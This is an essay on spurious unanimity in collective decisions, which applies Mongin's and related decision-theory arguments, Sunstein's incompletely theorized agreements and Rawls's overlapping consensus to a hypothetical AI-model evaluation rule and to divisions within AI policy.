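# When apparent consensus on AI safety policy rests on incompatible beliefs

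## What is an agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs?

Spurious unanimity is agreement in which everyone prefers the same option, but for conflicting reasons. Usually the parties disagree both about what they want and about what will happen, and the two disagreements cancel out. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin contrasted it with genuine unanimity, in which people also share their reasons. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what a government, a regulator or anyone else who decides for a group should do with such an agreement. The question matters for AI policy because the people negotiating it have very different forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

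### The trigger clause

Suppose a government proposes a rule for new AI models, called the trigger clause. Independent evaluators must run a fixed set of tests on each model before its developer may deploy it. If they find a dangerous capability, the regulator halts deployment; otherwise, it fast-tracks the model to approval. A safety group and an industry group both have to sign. The safety group wants a halt and thinks it will probably get one, while the industry group wants the fast track and is equally confident of getting it. Each group scores the two possible outcomes relative to the status quo, which it sets at 0.

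| Group | Chance of a finding | Value of the halt | Value of the fast track | What the group expects from the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | +1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6 |
| Industry | 0.1 | −3 | +1 | 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6 |

Each side expects to gain 0.6, so both sign. If *p* is the chance of a finding, the safety group expects to gain *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. The industry group expects to gain 1 − 4*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.25, so no value of *p* justifies both signatures. If the two groups discussed it and agreed on 0.5, each would expect to lose 1, and neither would sign.

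The vocabulary for cases like this comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A state is something outside the chooser's control that affects the result, here whether the evaluators find a dangerous capability. An outcome is what follows from an option in a given state, here the halt or the fast track. Utility measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome, and subjective probability measures how confident the person is that a state will occur. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

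The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker facing a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would be better, by 4.4 to 4. Similarly, if each group had assigned its worse outcome under the trigger clause −10 instead of −3, both would have refused to sign, because the expected utility of signing would have been 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1.

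Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank it higher too. In Mongin's account, the weak version applies only when everybody strictly prefers the option. The strong version also applies when some people are indifferent, as long as at least one person strictly prefers the option and nobody prefers the alternative. Both groups strictly prefer the trigger clause to the status quo, so even under the weak version, the government should adopt it.

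The finding that no shared forecast supports both signatures does not depend on comparing the two groups' utilities. A comparison is needed to claim that the clause does more harm than good whatever the evaluators find. Each outcome gives one group +1 and the other −3, and adding these to get −2 assumes that a unit of the safety group's utility is worth the same as a unit of the industry group's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no clear way to make such comparisons if utility only records a person's own preferences. Multiplying all the safety group's numbers by ten would change the total for the halt to +7, but it would not change any of the group's choices or the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25.

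The arithmetic closely follows a duel described in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either can back down. Each values killing the other at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. So both prefer the duel, and under the Pareto principle society should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society should not use the duellists' unanimity to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. This is close to Mongin's view that spurious unanimity carries no normative weight.

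The problem extends well beyond duels and mirror-image payoffs. Suppose two people rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all. Mongin shows that, in the standard model of subjective expected utility, there is always some event that the first person thinks more likely than not and the second thinks less likely than not. Both will therefore prefer an option that delivers the first person's favourite consequence if the event happens, and the second person's if it doesn't, to the reverse arrangement. There are infinitely many such options for every such pair of people. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems about combining people's preferences to this pattern.

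### Agreements that need no conflict of belief

Most agreements do not rest on incompatible beliefs. In the simplest case, the parties share both their beliefs and their values. For example, two safety groups that put the chance of a finding at 0.9 and score the outcomes at +1 and −3 will both support the trigger clause, and if they are wrong, they will be wrong for the same reason.

People can also agree because they want different things, with no factual dispute between them. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) describes Alice and Bob, who each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Bob the reverse. Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple, and each one's utility rises from 3 units to 4. Neither has made a mistake, so further discussion would not lead them to call off the trade.

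In a second trade, Ann and Bill each own an asset that will pay a dollar in a year. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the stock market will rise by more than ten percent, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it does not. Each now expects about $1.33 instead of $1, so together they expect about $2.67 from assets that will pay $2. The trade favors Ann only if the chance is above 0.5, and Bill only if it is below. An economist who wrote down only the four people's preferences would get the same equations for the fruit trade as for this one, up to a change of scale. Telling the two trades apart requires knowing why people want them, which a list of signatories does not show.

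A difference in beliefs is harmless when the choice doesn't depend on it. In another example from Gayer and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it works. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but will not risk being left destitute. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30 percent. He pays the $1 million for half of the profit, so he stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million. On average, he gains if the chance of success is above roughly 18 percent, and Agnes gains if it is above zero. Either could adopt the other's estimate and still sign. The trigger clause could be repaired in the same way. If the government paid developers for the delay after a halt and attached strict monitoring to the fast track, each group might value its worse outcome at +0.1. Both would then gain at every value of *p*, even if they still disagreed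 about it.

In real policy disputes, people can support the same policy because of beliefs about different things. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) separates agreement on values, agreement on beliefs about what a policy will do, and agreement on the policy itself. It uses the example of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. Pragmatists put the local community first, believe the road helps it, and want to keep the road. Optimists put the environment first and also want to keep the road, because they believe it helps the environment, for instance by drawing tourists who then care about the forest. Preservationists also put the environment first, but they believe the road damages it and want the road closed. Dryzek and Niemeyer count all three groups as disagreeing in their beliefs. But the Pragmatists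 and the Optimists could both be right, since a road can help a town and a forest at once, so their agreement rests on different but compatible beliefs. The Optimists and the Preservationists hold incompatible beliefs about the road's effect on the environment, and they are on opposite sides of the dispute.

### Insincere votes and vague words

Spurious unanimity is sincere, in that both groups prefer the trigger clause given what they believe. Mongin contrasts this with an election in which everyone votes for candidate X, some because they like X best and others for tactical reasons, although they would rather have W or Z. A few of X's voters may even think X the worst of the three. Because the voters don't all prefer X, the Pareto principle does not apply to the result. An AI company that dislikes the trigger clause but signs to improve its reputation would resemble those tactical voters.

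Reluctant support differs from tactical support, though the two are easy to confuse. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that parties to a mediation often accept an outcome only because they fear what would happen otherwise. Environmentalists may settle for "responsible development" when they think the likely alternative is irresponsible development. They genuinely prefer the settlement to that alternative, even if it is nowhere near their first choice, but their preference depends on what they compare the deal with. If the industry group expected the alternative to be a flat ban rather than the status quo, it might sign the trigger clause even with a high estimate of *p*, and we could then infer much less about its forecast from its signature.

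Vague wording produces another kind of false agreement, in which the parties do not support the same thing. Dryzek and Niemeyer take an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Christians may support religious toleration because they think each person answers to God for his or her own beliefs, Kantians because they prize autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they value individuality and the free play of ideas. Waldron thinks these reasons lead to different kinds of toleration, which support different actions in the very disputes where the principle is needed.

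The trigger clause would have this defect if it left "dangerous capability" undefined. The safety group might take the phrase to cover any measurable help to an attacker, and the industry group might take it to mean a demonstrated ability to cause mass casualties. Their estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 would then refer to different events, and both could be correct. A careful definition would expose the problem before anyone signed, but it would not prevent spurious unanimity. Even with the tests and the pass mark written into the clause, the two groups would still sign, knowing exactly what they disagreed about.

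### Three reasons to defer to an agreement

Whether this should concern a regulator depends on why the regulator cares about agreement. There are three common reasons, and conflicting beliefs weaken some more than others.

Agreement can be evidence that a policy is good. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it with a group that has to judge a matter of fact, such as whether some technology is safe. If each member is right more than half the time and the members judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60 percent of the time are right about 65 percent of the time by majority vote. The gain disappears if they all copy one opinion leader.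 It can also disappear if they misreport what they think, which voters sometimes have reason to do even when all of them want the right answer.

The theorem assumes that everyone is answering the same question. An official might know how the two groups value the outcomes of the trigger clause but have no idea how dangerous the models are. The official can infer from the safety group's signature that it puts the chance of a finding above 0.75, and from the industry group's that it puts the chance below 0.25. Together, the signatures are evidence that the groups disagree about how dangerous the models are, so the official shouldn't count them as two independent votes for the same conclusion.

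Another reason to defer is that the policy serves everyone's interests. Mongin thinks we should take very seriously the principle that if one option brings more welfare to every member of society than another, we should choose it. But this principle concerns welfare, and people can prefer what is bad for them, as a smoker does who would be better off quitting. Economists usually connect preference to welfare by assuming that people who trade freely must both expect to benefit, and so must both be better off. With the trigger clause, both groups may expect to benefit, but it doesn't follow that both are better off. One group will end up at +1 and the other at −3, and on any single forecast at least one of them should expect to lose. A deal can still be good for both sides even if one later loses. Barry loses $1 million if Agnes's company fails, but on his own pessimistic estimate the deal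 was good for both of them.

The remaining reason is consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Hobbes and Locke held that people can take on an obligation by agreeing to it. Most contract theorists today instead use agreement to reveal what reasons people have, so whether those reasons conflict matters a great deal on their view and less on the older one. Adults may bet on how an agreement will turn out, and an industry group that signed the trigger clause cannot complain when a finding halts its product. Mongin himself allows that spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people, but not one serious enough to call the idea into question. Candidate X, though elected by tactical votes, still holds office legitimately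 on that principle. But it is hard to say what people have consented to when each of them read the text differently, and the signatures of a safety group and an industry group do not bind the members of the public who would live with the models and were never asked.

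## Why might unanimous agreement lose its authority when the reasons conflict?

In 1995, Mongin proved an impossibility theorem about combining people's preferences when their beliefs differ. Most writers responded by giving up the Pareto principle, but they had to assume that whoever decides for the group should maximize expected utility, just as the individuals do. Mongin's 1997 argument reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. The problem it identifies comes from how people's reasons are distributed across the group, and it arises even when everyone has reflected carefully and can defend their preferences. Fleurbaey (2020), in the obituary *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, credits him with coining "spurious unanimity" and illustrates it with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

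### Preferences and reasons

Mongin considers an observer, either a policy-maker or someone making a moral judgement, who has to rank options for a group. He thinks any defensible version of the Pareto principle must meet three conditions. First, the observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another. Second, the bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason. Third, the observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, without adding an independent view of what is good for the group.

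If all three conditions hold, the observer can rely only on people's reasons. When everyone supports an option for the same reasons, the observer can adopt them. When the reasons conflict, the observer needs a rule for choosing between them, but the ban on outside considerations excludes any such rule. On Mongin's account, the deliberation then has no determinate outcome, so unanimity compels the observer neither to agree nor to disagree.

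Mongin argues that preferences are not reasons, a claim many economists would resist. Someone who prefers reading to gymnastics has not shown that skipping exercise is a good idea, and can't demand more money for libraries just because they like books. Mongin sees no reason why a taste should gain force when everybody shares it. People may also prefer something without having thought about its effects. If everyone wants a new motorway to take one route around the capital, an observer who knows only their preference can't tell whether they have considered the route's effects on the environment.

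The ban on outside considerations is easier to question. Mongin includes it because the Pareto principle is supposed to be individualistic, with the observer adding nothing. Real regulators usually have some evidence of their own. If a regulator had already tested a range of AI models, it could approve or reject the trigger clause based on the results. But it would then be relying on its tests rather than on the two signatures, which is enough for Mongin's argument.

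Mongin gives the example of a bridge between two countries. L is poor and has old traditions of handicraft and farming. Across the river, T is growing fast and has damaged its traditions and environment in the process. Some people in L want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect a bridge to flood the country with T's goods, people and techniques. The rest treasure it, but they think L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. An international organization will build the bridge at no cost to L as soon as its people agree. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin claims that the organization should not use this agreement to justify paying for it.

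Mongin assigns no utilities, so the example leaves open whether the agreement depends on the conflict between the groups' reasons. Suppose the modernizers would welcome a little convenience even if the old way of life survived. Then both groups would want the bridge if the traditionalists' forecast were correct, and the modernizers could learn that their own forecast was wrong without regretting their support. We need an example with numbers to rule this out.

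### The duel and the experts

In Gilboa and colleagues' duel example, each man's payoff is 1 for killing his opponent, 0 for no duel and −5 for dying. A man who thinks his chance of winning is *q* expects a payoff of *q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 6*q* − 5, from fighting. This is positive only if *q* is above 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. At 85 percent, he expects to gain 0.1.

Only one man can win, so their true chances of winning add up to 1, but two men who are both willing to fight have estimates of their own chances that add up to more than 5/3. If they shared a forecast, their expected utilities would always add up to −4 (−2 each at even odds), so at least one of them would back down. How confident a man must be to fight depends on how bad it is to lose. If each man valued his own death at only −1, he would fight at anything better than even odds, so a slight disagreement about who was the better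 shot could produce a duel.

Gilboa and colleagues trace the idea to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 described a decision-maker asking several experts how desirable the outcomes are and how likely the scenarios are. Raiffa noticed that every expert might prefer option *a* to option *b*, while someone who averaged the experts' utilities and averaged their probabilities would prefer *b*. He thought the averages gave the right answer. In the duel, the average utility is −2 if either man dies and 0 if there is no duel, so someone using the averages would call it off.

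People can also agree on a procedure because of incompatible beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters choosing a rule for deciding on an amendment. Some support the amendment and others oppose it, but each side thinks more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. They all support a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it, though at most one side can be right about the electorate.

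### Why small disagreements are enough

A short calculation lies behind Mongin's result that any difference in probabilities can produce spurious unanimity. Let one option, act *a*, deliver consequence *c* if some event *E* happens and *c*′ if it doesn't, and let act *b* do the reverse. For a person with probability *P* and utility *U*, the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* works out as

(2*P*(*E*) − 1) × (*U*(*c*) − *U*(*c*′)).

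Both brackets are positive for someone who thinks *E* more likely than not and prefers *c*. Both are negative for someone who thinks *E* less likely than not and prefers *c*′. The product is positive either way, so both people prefer *a*.

One person must give *E* a probability above one half and the other a probability below it, but this needn't be true of the event they originally disagreed on. In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which Mongin uses, people can divide events as finely as they like, so they can always construct a suitable *E*. Suppose two officials put the chance that evaluators will find a dangerous capability at 0.3 and 0.2. Let *E* be the event that the evaluators find something, or that they find nothing and a fair ten-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3. The first official gives *E* a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the second gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3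 = 0.44. If they rank any two consequences in opposite ways, they will agree on one of Mongin's acts for opposite reasons. If their estimates were 0.9 and 0.8 instead, *E* could require both a finding and a roll of 1 to 6, which would give probabilities of 0.54 and 0.48.

Options that depend on a die roll are a problem for a principle that is supposed to hold for every conceivable option. But no legislature would write a die roll into a statute, and we can't infer from such options how many of the policies people actually propose have the same structure.

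Mongin suspected, without trying to prove it, that other theories of rational choice would face the same difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* confirms this for one family of theories, in which people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In its example, two politicians share a range, from 0.2 to 0.8, and still reach a spurious consensus.

### Compromise when the facts are settled

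Mongin did not think that uncertainty was essential. In a variant of the bridge example, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end L's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The people he calls cynics want the old way of life gone but would rather not help the poor, while the sentimentalists want to help the poor but would be sorry to lose the old way of life. Mongin gives no numbers, but the following would fit.

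| Group | Old way of life ends | More convenience for the poor | Bridge as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Both groups support the bridge, and nobody has made a factual mistake. Mongin still thinks the observer should not endorse their agreement. The observer has to decide whether each consequence is good or bad, but the groups give opposite answers, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them.

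If he is right, much of the agreement in ordinary politics is spurious too. A bill might pair money for AI safety research with faster permits for data centers. A safety group wants the money and dislikes the permits, while an industry group wants the permits and resents the cost of the research, so both support the bill. Legislatures routinely pass such packages. They resemble what legal theorists call incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on why. In Alice and Bob's fruit trade, too, each transfer is good for one of them and bad for the other, yet hardly anyone would deny that an observer has some reason to approve of the trade.

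Mongin could accept some of this and still recommend the bill. If the package increases everyone's welfare, an observer can approve of it on those grounds without choosing between the cynics and the sentimentalists, because any weighted average of their scores for the bridge is +2. More generally, if people assign the same probabilities and each expects to gain, every weighted average of their expected utilities also shows a gain, so Raiffa's reversal can occur only when their probabilities differ.

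An observer could still reject the bridge by judging its two consequences separately. Siding with the sentimentalists about the old way of life and with the cynics about the poor would give it a score of −2. But nobody in L has that combination of values, and it is hard to see why anyone there would adopt it. Combining one party's values with the other's forecast is much more natural. For example, if the evaluators keep finding dangerous capabilities, the industry group can come to regret signing the trigger clause without changing any of its values.

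### Can values be mistaken?

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, build on this difference. They find the Pareto principle compelling when there is no uncertainty, so they would not share Mongin's objection to the second bridge. In their view, trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes cannot be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean someone has made a mistake.

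They take both cases to the extreme. Suppose Alice gets nothing from bananas and Bob nothing from apples. Their trade makes even more sense than before, and no outsider has any reason to talk them out of it. Then suppose Ann is certain that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill is certain it won't, and they bet on it. One of them must be wrong, and neither can sensibly defend their certainty by saying "there's no disputing taste." Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler quote game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that people can ask for expert advice on probabilities but not on what their tastes should be. Gayer and colleagues add the case of a ring that sells for $100. If the buyer finds it beautiful, nobody should object. If the buyer thinks it can foretell the future, and the seller knows it can't, the sale looks more like a hoax.

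For Mongin, conflicting reasons are enough to weaken the authority of a unanimous conclusion. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue instead that such a conclusion loses much of its appeal when accepting it means conceding that somebody's reasoning was wrong. Their account is more useful for judging policy because it counts against unanimity in the duel and the trigger clause but not in compromises or fruit trades.

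This argument depends on separating values from beliefs, which are often mixed together in politics. Mongin's cynics, for example, dislike helping the poor because they expect better-off poor people to demand more of a say in politics, which they consider disruptive. Their dislike is partly based on a forecast that could be false. Mongin reports a similar criticism of economists who object to the Pareto principle only when outcomes are uncertain, which is that what they call a final outcome always has further, uncertain consequences. The industry group's −3 for a halt presumably includes guesses about lost revenue and about what competitors will do in the meantime. If the two sides' values turned out to include incompatible forecasts, their compromise would be spurious on either account.

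Political values are also not much like a taste for apples. Someone who thinks it wrong to keep people poor to preserve political calm believes that the cynics are mistaken, and many philosophers would agree that moral views can be mistaken. This weakens the slogan that tastes cannot be wrong, though it doesn't rescue Mongin's extension. A more modest version of the slogan would be enough for most purposes. Two groups that disagree about what an AI model can do can often agree on a test to settle the matter. There is no such test for how to weigh a month's delay against a small risk of disaster, and a regulator has less standing to correct people about that.

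### What the argument leaves standing

None of this shows that a unanimous vote is illegitimate. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty because deciding on something is different from preferring it, and voters propose a decision for the whole community. If everyone in L voted for the bridge in a referendum, L's government would have a mandate to accept it. The international organization, which does not answer to L's voters, would still have to judge whether the bridge was a good idea, and the conflicting forecasts behind the vote would not help it do so. Mongin's premises also leave out consent, which is an act that changes what others may do to a person, not a preference or a reason for one. Someone who thinks the duellists have a right to fight can therefore accept every step of his argument.

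Two published replies defend the unrestricted Pareto principle for trades between willing adults. In the first, *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014), Duffie imagines two investors who know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and that they can't both expect to gain on any single forecast. They still want to trade, and nobody else will be harmed. Duffie sees no good philosophical reason to stop them, and finds the Pareto principle more persuasive than the proposed alternatives.

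Duffie also denies that beliefs deserve special treatment, since both beliefs and utilities reflect "personal taste". Part of the case is mathematical. Ann puts the chance of expensive oil at 2/3 and Bill puts it at 1/3. Bill will make the same choices as someone who agrees with Ann about the odds but values a dollar four times as much if oil is cheap. A regulator cannot tell from Bill's choices alone whether he is betting on a forecast or insuring himself against cheap oil, when he would badly need money.

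The equivalence holds, but it matters less outside anonymous markets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out that we can learn people's probabilities by asking them. Parties to a policy debate often volunteer their forecasts and argue about them, which they would have no reason to do if forecasts were only matters of taste.

Crès and Tvede (2018) give the other reply in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They accept that we can tell beliefs and tastes apart, but argue that a consistent regulator must permit bets anyway. In their example, Ann and Bill each have $1 whatever happens to the price of oil, and Cai and Djal join them. Cai shares Ann's forecast, and will have $2 if oil is expensive but only 10 cents if it is cheap. Djal shares Bill's forecast and is in the opposite position. Ann agrees to pay Cai $1 if oil is cheap, in return for $1 if it is expensive. Cai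 gets insurance, and Ann gets a deal that she and Cai both think favors her. Bill and Djal make the mirror-image deal.

Within each pair the beliefs are identical, so the regulator should allow both trades. It should also allow them to take place side by side, since that involves no new dealings between people who disagree. But all four would end up with the same money if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. Crès and Tvede argue that if the regulator approves of that combined result, it should still approve when Cai and Djal drop out, leaving only Ann's bet with Bill. They prove that the only policy meeting all three conditions is to allow every trade that the parties want.

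Critics of betting usually reject the step that puts the two approved trades side by side, and Crès and Tvede themselves give the best reason for rejecting it. Suppose two people disagree about whether taking a pink pill will save their lives or kill them, and not taking it will have the opposite effect. If one of them brings the regulator a plan, the regulator can only say "try it and see". If both bring opposite plans, the regulator knows that one of them will die. Crès and Tvede admit that this is troubling, but they compare it to religion. Believers and nonbelievers cannot all be right about whether God exists, yet few of us would want the state to intervene for that reason. The last step is also open to doubt, because when Cai and Djal leave, the package loses the insurance that gave the regulator a good reason to approve it.

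Their warning about intrusive government is persuasive in markets, where refusing to defer means forbidding something that two adults want to do with their own money. But while each person can decide whether to swallow a pill, L has to decide as a group whether to build a bridge. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler make the same point about nuclear power plants and wars. When a government defers to the signatories of the trigger clause, it imposes their deal on everyone else, so a concern for liberty does not clearly favor deferring. Duffie's defence does not cover this case either, because it explicitly excludes harm to third parties.

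Autonomy may not support the Pareto principle in any case. The legal scholar Daniel Farber argues that the two have no deep connection, because libertarians want people to get what they choose, while followers of the Pareto principle want people to get what they should have chosen to advance their own welfare. Thoma (2020) notes that we might defer to people's preferences out of respect for their autonomy, or out of humility about whether we know what is good for them. Humility is a good reason not to overrule Alice about apples, but a weaker reason to endorse a bet, because a regulator can know that one side must be wrong without knowing which.

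Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, show how little agreement can be worth when it comes from ignorance. Teresa, a stranger, can give two children who are going blind one of two medicines. One leaves both with a considerable impairment. The other fully cures the first child and leaves the second severely impaired. Teresa knows which child the second medicine would cure, but the second child's guardian doesn't and accepts it as a fair gamble. Teresa cannot justify choosing it by pointing to the guardian's agreement, because she knows the guardian would refuse if better informed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made the patients children because respect for an adult's autonomy might be a separate reason to go along with the gamble. A safety group and an industry group can claim that respect when the risks fall on themselves, particularly if each has heard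 the other's forecast before signing.

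## When is it right to act together without agreeing on why?

If people had to agree on their reasons before acting together, they would pass very few laws. Voters support public schools because they want skilled workers, informed citizens, or somewhere safe for children to go while their parents work, and no legislature requires them to agree on the best reason before it passes a budget. Another drawback of waiting for agreement is that the status quo stays in force in the meantime.

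There is also a moral argument for acting together without agreeing on why. Rawls (1987) argues in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that people in a free society will always disagree about the meaning and purpose of life, and that a state could keep them all committed to one doctrine only through oppression. If he is right, requiring people to agree on their reasons before they act means either never acting or forcing some of them to adopt others' convictions.

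### Agreeing on the case and leaving the theory open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this practice its usual name. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a city may refuse a permit for a march because residents dislike the marchers' message. One judge values free speech because it serves democracy, another because it respects individual autonomy, and the third because open debate helps people find the truth. All three accept that a city may not refuse a permit just because a message is unpopular, so they can order the city to grant this one and give that rule as their reason. They don't have to settle why free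 speech matters, or decide how far the law protects commercial advertising, where their theories might lead to different rulings.

Such agreements let the court decide the case. Sunstein also considers them an important source of social stability and a way for people with very different views to show each other respect. Here the court rules against the city without telling anyone that their deepest convictions are false.

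In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein adds the reverse case, in which people writing a constitution can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires in practice. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described a similar agreement on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Supporters of bitterly opposed ideologies said they agreed on the list of rights, provided nobody asked them why.

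Sunstein's judges agree on both the verdict and the narrow explanation for it. The natural explanation for the trigger clause would be that test results should decide whether a developer may deploy a model, but neither group believes this. The safety group scores the fast track at −3, although a model gets it only after the evaluators find nothing. The industry group scores the halt at −3, although the regulator orders it only after a finding. Each group accepts the rule because it expects the tests to give the result it wants, so their agreement lacks the shared explanation that Sunstein describes.

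### Moral reasons for the same principles

Rawls sets a higher standard. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines all support the same political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions. Sunstein's 1995 article is mostly about agreement on particular outcomes, whereas Rawls requires agreement on the principles themselves, with each party accepting them for its own moral reasons.

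Rawls's model case has three parties that support the same political conception of justice. One belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration and supports the basic liberties. Another holds a general liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider doctrine behind its support, but thinks the political values in the conception normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises.

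Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that lasts only while it suits everyone's interests. His example is a treaty between two rival states, each of which would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. To tell the two apart, he asks whether each party would keep supporting the principles if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

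The trigger clause fails too. The industry group expects to gain 0.6 from the clause but would gain 1 from a guaranteed fast track, so it would drop the tests if it could write the rules alone. If the safety group could do so, it would replace the tests with a halt. This may not matter much if bargains between self-interested parties can last. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, challenges Rawls's view that such bargains are inherently unstable. Rawls's view depends on the assumption that self-interested reasoning can't lead people to cooperate or moderate their demands.

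A bigger problem for applying Rawls to AI policy is that his test covers changes in the parties' power but not in their information. He says their support will survive a shift in power as long as they do not revise their views. He also thinks an agreement on justice is worthless unless people agree on how to assess evidence when they apply it, and he would have them rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. Forecasts of what AI systems will do are very controversial. Rawls gives us good reasons to cooperate with people whose religion we reject, but he does not extend those reasons to people who expect a policy to have the opposite effect from the one we expect.

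Some of his successors are more permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, many liberal philosophers think the state may coerce people only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse the law. Most of them require reasons that everyone can share, or at least has access to. A minority, called convergence theorists, allow each person to have different reasons. *Public Justification* compares this to a fruit trade like Alice and Bob's, in which one trader may want the bananas for a religious ritual that makes no sense to the other.

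Even convergence theorists do not accept every reason. Gerald Gaus, for example, requires a reason to withstand new information and sustained, forceful criticism from other people. A belief that God commands toleration might meet that standard for the person who holds it. The forecasts behind the trigger clause can't both meet it, because enough test results would undermine at least one of them.

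### Two camps in AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using incompletely theorized agreements to bring together two loosely defined camps in AI policy. The near-term camp works on harms that AI systems already cause, such as algorithmic bias and intrusive surveillance. The long-term camp worries about much more capable systems, which might threaten the survival of whole societies. Stix and Maas think people overstate the differences between the camps, and that policymakers will listen more to a united front than to what look like competing interest groups.

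They support this with examples from other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and may have lost influence over policy as a result. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few chosen cases are weak evidence that unity produces results. The missile-defence case also fits the proposal poorly, because those scientists agreed on their reasons as well as their goals. They shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and persuaded policymakers of it.

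Stix and Maas recommend setting theory aside only when a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They suggest four areas for cooperation:

- **Research norms.** Both camps might want researchers to take more care before releasing work that others could misuse. The near-term camp would be thinking of crime, misinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the long-term camp of the eventual open development of advanced AI.
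- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both camps have already worked together on international rules.
- **Public debate.** AI-generated disinformation damages a society's ability to make informed decisions, which matters for present-day politics and for handling later dangers.
- **Manipulation and surveillance.** The near-term camp objects to companies and governments using opaque systems to steer people's behavior. The long-term camp fears that someone could use such tools to fix one set of values in place indefinitely.

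In each area, both camps could be right. Someone who opposes disinformation because of the next election would not stop opposing it if they learned that advanced AI was close, and would probably oppose it more strongly. Mongin's argument about conflicting reasons therefore has little force here, at least while the policies stay general. A more specific rule about which research to withhold could still divide the camps if, for example, publishing a method would help outsiders both to detect bias and to build more powerful systems.

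Stix and Maas identify several risks in their own proposal. These agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends, so a new question may suddenly split the parties. They are stopgaps, and adopting one too early can cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to prefer a different policy. A badly drafted agreement may also settle on a vague principle that commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", instead of a specific commitment like a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others might contest their assumptions that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying disputes are hard to resolve.

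Their remedy for vagueness, staying close to concrete policies, does not protect against spurious unanimity, as the trigger clause shows.

### Common ground on AGI

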